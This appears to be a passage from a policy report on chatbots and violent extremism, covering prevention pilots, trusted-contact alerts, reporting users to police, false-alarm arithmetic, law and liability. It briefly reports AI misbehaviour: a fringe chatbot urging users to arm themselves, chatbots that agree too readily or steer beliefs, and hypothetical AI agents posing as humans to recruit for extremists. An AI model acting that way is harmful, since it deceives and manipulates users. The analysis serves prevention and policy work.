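Involving another person addresses the closed loop most directly. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend, relative or carer, whom the company may notify if its automated systems and reviewers detect a serious concern (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). In the ISD study, Claude encouraged users to have difficult conversations with people they trusted.

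Neither measure would help everyone. Chail hid his plan from his family, so he is unlikely to have nominated one of them. Someone whose closest friends are on an extremist forum might follow the advice to talk to a trusted friend and come back more committed. A chatbot could reduce this risk by asking who the friend is, or by suggesting someone outside the group. There is little evidence yet on how often these measures lead to a real conversation.

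### Counter Conversations

If private attention can draw people into extremism, it might also help them leave. ISD (2016) found only isolated attempts to contact extremists online, with anecdotal evidence that they worked. *Counter Conversations* (Davey, Birdwell and Skellett, 2018) describes a larger pilot on Facebook, funded by the company. Software searched for violent or dehumanising comments on pages that attracted far-right or Islamist extremists, and ISD staff then reviewed the commenters' public profiles.

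| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Commented on the selected pages | More than 42,000 |
| Flagged by the software | About 7,000 |
| Sampled for review by staff | 1,600 |
| Selected for contact | 814 |
| Contacted | 569 |
| Replied | 112 |
| Exchanged at least five messages | 76 |
| Showed a possible positive effect | 8 |

According to the BBC's *Facebook Messenger used to fight extremism*, the 11 people who did the messaging were former extremists, survivors of terrorism or trained counsellors, and were paid £25 an hour. A conversation counted as possibly positive if the person contacted said it had changed their views, acknowledged that their posts might hurt others, or wanted to continue by phone or in person.

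Davey and colleagues emphasise that one in ten sustained conversations met this standard. As a share of everyone contacted, the figure is 1.4 per cent. That could still be worthwhile for people whom no other service would reach, but the signs of change were weak. Of those who suggested they had changed their minds, two in five, or at most about three people, stopped posting extremist content on their Facebook walls. They may have kept reading it or posted it elsewhere. Davey and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect, or rule out that contact hardened some people's views.

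This pilot can't show that one-to-one interaction matters more to radicalisation than broad exposure to extremist content, though the 2026 ISD study cites it for that claim. The pilot didn't compare one-to-one interaction with another channel, such as by showing counter-propaganda to a group of similar people in their feeds. It also tested whether strangers could start to draw people out of extremism, which may work differently from drawing them in. Davey and colleagues do argue that recruiters build trust in private messages, but this was a reason for running the pilot, not a result.

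The claim may still be right, and Berger's account of the Islamic State's supporters is better, though incomplete, evidence for it. A proper test of the reverse process would randomly assign people to receive private messages, the same arguments in their feeds, or nothing. The pilot had too few staff to contact 245 of the people it selected. Comparing them with the people it did contact could have given a rough estimate of the effect of contact, but could not have shown how contact compares with exposure.

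Two details are relevant to chatbots. The person who answered fastest sustained more than 80 per cent of conversations, one of which ran to over 500 exchanges. A chatbot can always answer immediately, although this person may also have been better at the job in other ways. In all eight promising conversations, people discussed extremism openly with a stranger, but all seven people who learned that they were part of an intervention broke off contact or became aggressive.

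### Chatbots in prevention work

Experiments by Costello and colleagues show that chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, but most participants were ordinary survey volunteers. The use of chatbots with people at risk of violence, as part of preventing and countering violent extremism (P/CVE), is much less developed. *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (Blasiak, 2026) describes a research programme with Austrian public funding that is designing such tools with youth workers and organisations that help people leave extremism. The team has begun controlled experiments with early versions but reports no results for people at risk, and Blasiak calls the approach largely untested in P/CVE.

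Existing online measures, such as adverts that redirect people from extremist searches, usually involve a single click and build no trust. A chatbot might be able to keep a hesitant person talking long enough to introduce them to a human worker. Hall feared that recruiters might use the same kind of handover from bot to human.

The practitioners whom Blasiak's team consulted all agreed that chatbots should support human relationships, not replace them. They worried about covert or pushy use, and about who would be responsible if somebody disclosed a plan. They also feared that a badly timed message, or a chatbot that didn't make clear it wasn't a person, could permanently put someone off seeking help. The seven hostile reactions on Facebook give this fear some support. An honest chatbot would have to identify itself at the start, which might mean fewer replies but would prevent people from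 finding out later.

The practitioners who would use these tools don't agree on when to step in. They followed different procedures in different places, and those in Germany described far-right scenes that varied between regions. A developer would have to choose a threshold for intervention that practitioners have not agreed on. Blasiak therefore recommends limiting chatbots to early, low-risk contact, with a clear route to a human. Dukić and colleagues similarly propose independently evaluated pilots in which chatbots help with tasks such as sorting incoming cases.

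### Fringe bots, bias and the power to steer

Safeguards on mainstream chatbots could push people towards worse ones. In the ISD study, 1 in 30 mainstream replies were higher-risk, compared with 9 in 10 from Gab's Arya. Suppose mainstream companies eliminated all their risky replies by refusing every conversation of this kind, and a share f of the users they refused moved to Arya. The total number of risky replies would fall only if

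0.9 × f < 1/30

which means that f must be below about 3.7 per cent, or 1 user in 27. This assumes that people talk as much to Arya as they did to the mainstream chatbot. It also treats all higher-risk replies alike, although Arya's included the instruction "Arm your household now", as Tech and Social Cohesion report.

We don't know how many people would switch to another chatbot if theirs didn't agree with them. Many members of banned Reddit communities did not follow them to new sites, but moving would have meant losing touch with other members, whereas someone who wants a chatbot to agree with them can find another in minutes. A chatbot that disagrees but keeps talking gives people less reason to leave than one that refuses to discuss the subject, though some will still leave because they want to be told they are right.

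Some of the remedy therefore lies outside the mainstream chatbots. App stores could set conditions for products such as Arya. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), which works with technology companies on terrorist use of their services, proposes safeguards in how developers evaluate open models, which anyone can download and run, and in how websites distribute them. It opposes banning these models. The safeguards could make unsafe versions harder for casual users to find, but would not recover copies that people already have.

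Correction can also feel like surveillance or political bias. Privacy campaigners said Facebook was straying into surveillance when it funded Counter Conversations. Silicon Republic also reports complaints that the project used fake profiles, which Facebook's own rules forbid. A chatbot that suddenly asks about violence may remind users that a company could be reading their messages. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people saw chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased, so even a fair correction may look partisan.

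Some complaints about bias will be justified. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* says that vague company rules have often led chatbots to restrict lawful speech unduly, although some models had become more open by April 2025. Rice accepts that people disagree about where the risk begins when a user is only venting. Elevate fails a chatbot on a conversation when a majority of judges do, but a majority can share the same political blind spot. One check would be to give a chatbot equally hostile grievances from the left, the right and different religions, and see whether it challenges them equally. The chatbot could also leave ordinary political opinions alone and challenge only false claims, collective blame and talk of violence.

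A chatbot that can steer people away from extremism could also steer them towards other beliefs. GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at opposing them, and the company or government that controls its instructions decides which it does. One reason to worry about this is that the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that widely used models from five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The Board could not say whether anyone had intended this.

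Telling a chatbot to be truthful helps, but true statements can still mislead, and many political disagreements are about values. Outsiders can judge a chatbot against the deliberative polls that Hewitt and colleagues used for comparison. The developer did not choose that standard, although somebody still has to select the polls' briefings and experts.

Dukić and colleagues would also make companies disclose what behaviour they train their chatbots for and what instructions they give them. Disclosure would let outsiders check how a company uses its power to influence users, though it would not remove that power. This safeguard would work best for a prevention chatbot that tells people what it is for and lets them leave. It would offer less protection to someone who opened a general-purpose chatbot for help with a CV and did not know that it was also designed to change their politics.

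## Referral, reporting and law

Other people can often notice a human recruiter at work. Parents see a teenager withdraw, teachers hear a change in how he talks, and informants join the same online groups. With a chatbot, usually only the company that runs it can read the conversation.

Relatives may still notice changes in the person. Jaswant Singh Chail's family knew he was leaving home but never saw his messages. The company behind Replika had the messages but presumably knew little else about his life. Because each side has only part of the evidence, it matters a great deal when a company shares what it knows, and with whom.

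### From a helpline to the police

A company's mildest option is to show the user where to get help. ChatGPT already suggests local crisis lines to people in distress. This barely affects the user's privacy, because no other person has to learn about the conversation. But a crisis line may have little to offer a man who is calm and convinced that elites are replacing him with migrants. A service that helps people leave extremist movements would suit him better.

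A company can also contact someone the user trusts, as OpenAI does with its Trusted Contact feature. The nominated person must accept the role. ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person, and reviewers aim to check the conversation within an hour. The notification gives a general reason but no transcript. OpenAI designed the feature for self-harm, so a user who talks only about killing his manager would not trigger it. Some attackers also talk about their own death, as Chail did, so a similar feature might alert someone. However, the message would mention self-harm and not the planned attack.

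Parents get somewhat broader warnings. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents whose account is linked to a teenager's when it deactivates the teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

A company could take the stronger step of referring a user to a prevention programme such as Britain's Prevent, which tries to support people at risk of being drawn into terrorism. Dukić and colleagues want companies to set up referral routes for cases that fall short of imminent harm. These would suit a user whose beliefs are hardening but who has no plan, a case in which the police may be able to do very little. The community safety policy that OpenAI published in April 2026 covers helplines, relatives and the police, but not counter-extremism programmes. Adding them would be difficult, because not every country has one and Prevent already has a heavy caseload.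 A user might also see little difference between a referral to Prevent and a report to the police.

Closing an account protects the company's service more reliably than it protects the public. Dukić and colleagues warn that a ban with no other action can amount to "harm deferral rather than harm reduction", since the user can move to another chatbot. The company can also no longer see what that person does next. OpenAI lets users appeal against a ban, and in October 2026 it announced steps short of one. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

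The most serious step is a report to the police, which OpenAI makes when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Staff first investigate the most worrying cases in more depth, using structured criteria. The company treats suicide differently. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* describes an earlier version of the policy, under which OpenAI did not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

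The police can also request a user's data from the company. Under OpenAI's (2026) data request policy, in force since January, governments can obtain this data through valid legal process, or without such process in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. This helps investigators only once they have a suspect.

### What happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned the attacker's account but did not tell the police. Its automated system had flagged the account in June 2025 over conversations that described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy legal clinic. Staff reviewed the account before banning it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold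 for a report.

Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that on 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old attacker killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at a school. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. After her name became public, OpenAI found her second account and gave the police that too.

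O'Leary writes that OpenAI had brought in mental health and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria. Under the new criteria, a user may pose an imminent risk without mentioning a target, a weapon and a time. O'Leary says that under these criteria OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. The company seems to have begun this work before the attack, which suggests a safeguard that would take fairly little effort. When a company lowers its threshold for reporting, it can recheck the accounts it banned under the old one. O'Leary does not say whether OpenAI did this.

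British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco in September 2026. Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The suit alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relies on the Guardian's reporting, attributes this allegation to whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The allegation doesn't necessarily contradict O'Leary, because staff could have wanted to call the police about a case that fell short of the written threshold.

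We can't tell whether a call would have prevented the attack. The call would have come about eight months before the attack, so the police would have needed grounds to act and a reason to stay interested. We could learn from the chat logs how specific the attacker had been, but the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI refused to share them with the government (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI may just be following its policy of waiting for legal process when there is no emergency. A court could order disclosure as part of the lawsuit.

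The case also looks clearer in hindsight than it did in June 2025, when nobody knew which of the users who talked about violence would carry out an attack.

### Why most alarms would be false

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that one billion people use a chatbot and that one in a million of them will attack someone, which makes 1,000 attackers. This is generous, since the European figures used earlier imply roughly 100 terrorist attacks a year among a billion people. A detector catches 99 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

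attackers flagged = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

others flagged = 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one flagged user in 1,000 is an attacker, even though the detector sounds extremely accurate. The general formula is

share of flagged users who are attackers = bs ÷ (bs + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate of attackers, s is the share of attackers the detector catches, and f is the share of other users it wrongly flags. When b is this small, f matters far more than s. A perfect catch rate would find only 10 more attackers, while cutting f to a tenth would spare about 900,000 people a false alarm.

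Human review can reduce false alarms. Suppose reviewers recognise 90 per cent of the attackers they see and wrongly report 1 per cent of the others. A narrower trigger can also reduce false alarms, and might flag only users who mention both a weapon and a particular target. Suppose this trigger catches half of the attackers and wrongly flags one in 100,000 other users.

| Method | Users whose chats staff read | Users reported to police | Attackers among them | Attackers missed |
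|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad detector alone | 0 | about 1,001,000 | 990 (0.1%) | 10 |
| Broad detector and review | about 1,001,000 | about 10,900 | 891 (8%) | 109 |
| Narrow detector alone | 0 | about 10,500 | 500 (5%) | 500 |
| Narrow detector and review | about 10,500 | about 550 | 450 (82%) | 550 |

With the narrow detector and review, most reports are correct, but more than half of the attackers go unreported. The broad detector with review misses far fewer attackers but produces about 10,000 wrong reports. At ten minutes each, reading a million conversations would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 100 full-time staff for a year. A large company could afford that. The bigger problem is that strangers would read the private conversations of a million people, nearly all of them harmless.

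The table is probably too optimistic. It assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent of the detector's, but a crime writer whose drafts fool the software may also fool a person. It also assumes that nearly all attackers reveal something to the chatbot, but some would not mention their plans and others would use a different service. A company would also struggle to measure its catch rate, because it would have few confirmed attackers to test the detector on.

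A detector for extremist beliefs rather than threats would also perform poorly. Fewer than 1 per cent of people with radical beliefs turn to violence, so even if it identified those beliefs perfectly, more than 99 per cent of the people it flagged would never attack anyone. This is a good reason to report people to the police only when they show signs of acting on their beliefs, and otherwise to respond within the conversation or offer help.

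OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). At that pace it would make about 800 a year, for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Either its detectors are very selective or its reviewers dismiss nearly everything the detectors flag. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo notes that the company did not give a figure for earlier quarters, a breakdown by country or type of threat, or the number of arrests or charges.

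OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not said which figures it will include. The most useful ones would be the number of accounts flagged, reviewed and referred, and what the police found in each case. OpenAI could also count the attackers whose accounts it had seen but not reported. Without that number, a low rate of false alarms could mean that the company reports hardly anyone.

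### What a report costs the user

One of the cases OpenAI cites as a success also illustrates the risks. Brazilian authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released in August 2026 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

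The report may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but otherwise a man lost nearly two months of freedom over things he typed to a chatbot. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The replies could change how the messages read, for example by showing that he was using ChatGPT to write a story or that it had suggested the subject. A company that reports a user should therefore preserve both sides of the relevant exchange, and hand over both if the law allows.

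Reporting can also make people less willing to talk. Someone with violent thoughts might tell a chatbot what he would never tell a relative, and a good reply might persuade him to get help. If he expects the police to see what he writes, he may say nothing, or switch to an open model on his own computer, where no company can see the conversation. There is no good estimate of how many users would do this. But people with a plan to hide are the most likely to switch, so the users whom companies can still monitor would increasingly be careless or innocent.

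Dukić and colleagues would limit reports to what is necessary and proportionate, with minimal data, proper records and outside oversight. They also want the law, rather than each company, to define when a company must or may report a user. Publishing that threshold would let users know when they could be reported, but it would also help a careful attacker learn what to avoid saying.

### What the law covers

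Most of the relevant laws deal with posts on platforms, with risky technology in general, or with suicide. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, which is in the first group, requires services that host users' content to assess and reduce the risk of illegal material, including terrorist content. A chatbot built into such a service may fall under the Act, but Dukić and colleagues found in July 2026 that standalone chatbots remained outside it. A forum operator therefore had duties over a member's terrorist post that the maker of a standalone chatbot did not have if the chatbot produced the same text.

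By then the British government had declined to support amendments that would have imposed stronger risk-assessment duties on chatbots, and was looking instead to bring chatbots within the existing Act. This would close the most obvious gap, but rules about illegal content would still miss much of what worries Dukić and colleagues, such as support for conspiracy theories, which is often lawful. They want Ofcom, the regulator, to require tests of long conversations and monitoring after release, and the government to create a legal basis for independent audits.

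The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, including risks to minors and to public debate. It covers harm from a platform's design as well as from single posts, but it doesn't clearly extend to a private conversation with a standalone chatbot. The EU's other main law in this area, the Artificial Intelligence Act, sorts AI systems by risk, and most chatbots fall into categories where the main duty is to be transparent with users.

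Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned certain kinds of manipulation. The ban covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. In both cases the system must distort behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A bot that extremists built to recruit lonely teenagers would probably qualify. An ordinary chatbot that agrees too readily is a harder case, because its developer could argue that it never set out to manipulate anyone. A chatbot that changed only people's beliefs, and not their behaviour, might also fall outside the ban.

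In the United States, New York and California were early to regulate companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users in certain circumstances that they are not talking to a person. California adds protections for minors, including regular reminders to take a break. Neither law requires a procedure for users who talk about killing someone else. Telling users that they are talking to a machine may also do little to weaken a chatbot's influence, since in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, advice had the same effect on people's judgement whether they thought a person or a machine had written it.

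| Law | What it mainly regulates | Would it cover a chatbot that gradually endorsed a user's extremist beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Content, and the systems that spread it | Not if the chatbot was standalone, as of July 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | The design of large platforms | Not clearly |
| EU AI Act | The design of AI systems | Only if it met the test for harmful manipulation |
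| New York and California companion laws | The relationship with the user | Not directly, since the required procedures concern suicide and self-harm |

The state laws come closest to regulating the relationship between user and chatbot, which is what lawmakers should regulate if a chatbot works like a recruiter. Lawmakers could extend these laws to require a procedure for threats to others as well. It would be much more difficult to legislate against the slower hardening of a user's beliefs, because a legislature would have to define which beliefs a chatbot must challenge.

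### Who is liable

When a chatbot contributes to an attack, responsibility might lie with the user, the developer of the model, the company that built a product on it, or the app store that distributed it. Dukić and colleagues say the law leaves this unclear, which gives companies little incentive to pay for better safeguards. They point to lawsuits in California that accuse Meta and YouTube of designing addictive products. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot whose developer had trained it to keep people talking, even if no single reply broke a rule.

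British Columbia's lawsuit relies heavily on a different argument, that OpenAI should have warned the police. If courts accept it, companies will have a strong reason to report more people. A company that faced large damages for missing an attacker and no penalty for reporting an innocent user would tend to choose the broad detector in the example, with its 10,000 wrong reports. Any new duty to report would therefore need a penalty for careless reports, or at least protection for companies that followed a reasonable procedure but got it wrong.

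Dukić and colleagues suggest borrowing from the rules that let clinicians break confidentiality when a patient is dangerous. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist can question the patient and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week, while a chatbot company has only text from millions of strangers. For reasons like this, Dukić and colleagues do not want AI companies simply to inherit clinicians' duties.

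Their proposed threshold for reporting is a "credible and imminent risk of serious harm". OpenAI says the Tumbler Ridge account did not meet a similar standard in June 2025, so such a law might not have required it to call the police. Their other proposals might have made more difference. A referral route for less urgent cases would have given OpenAI an option between a ban and a police report. Companies would also have to write down their criteria, name a person responsible for each decision and keep a record of it, which would make it easier to establish whether OpenAI's leaders overruled its staff.

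### Should AI be allowed to make first contact?

In *When AI Agents Recruit*, Yeo addresses a different danger, a bot that approaches people on behalf of an extremist group. He argues that AI is already persuasive enough for this and only has to make credible first contact with strangers. He would therefore ban AI agents from contacting people who have not asked to be contacted, and from running invented identities on the open web. Platforms would have to link each account to a human. Developers would have to stop their agents from opening social media accounts, sending unsolicited messages or pretending to be human.

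An advantage of this rule is that nobody has to decide whether a message is extremist. Islamic State supporters often began with small talk, which no content filter would catch. A platform could act against an automated account just for making the approach. Extremists would ignore the law, but they would still need accounts on platforms that enforced it.

The ban would have made no difference in most known cases, because the users went to the chatbot themselves. First contact is also hard to define, since an agent might reply to a public post or wait in a group until somebody spoke to it. A human recruiter could send the first message and leave the rest to software, technically complying with the ban while avoiding most of the labour. Developers' safeguards would not constrain extremists who ran a modified open model.

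Yeo would apply the ban to harmless agents too. This could stop a delivery company's agent from messaging a neighbour about a parcel, or a prevention service from using a chatbot to approach people at risk. Linking every account to a person would do wider harm, since dissidents and people trying to leave violent groups may depend on anonymity. A platform that held their identities could leak them or have to hand them to a hostile government.

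A narrower version would keep much of the benefit. Platforms could require automated accounts to identify themselves and limit how many strangers each operator's accounts may contact. The limit addresses a recruiting bot's main advantage, which is volume. In the earlier invented example, limiting the software to the 20 conversations a human recruiter could manage would cut its gain from 20 recruits to 0.02, a tenth of what the human would recruit. Platforms would still have to recognise when one operator runs many accounts, but they could start with accounts that behave suspiciously and would not need to identify every user.
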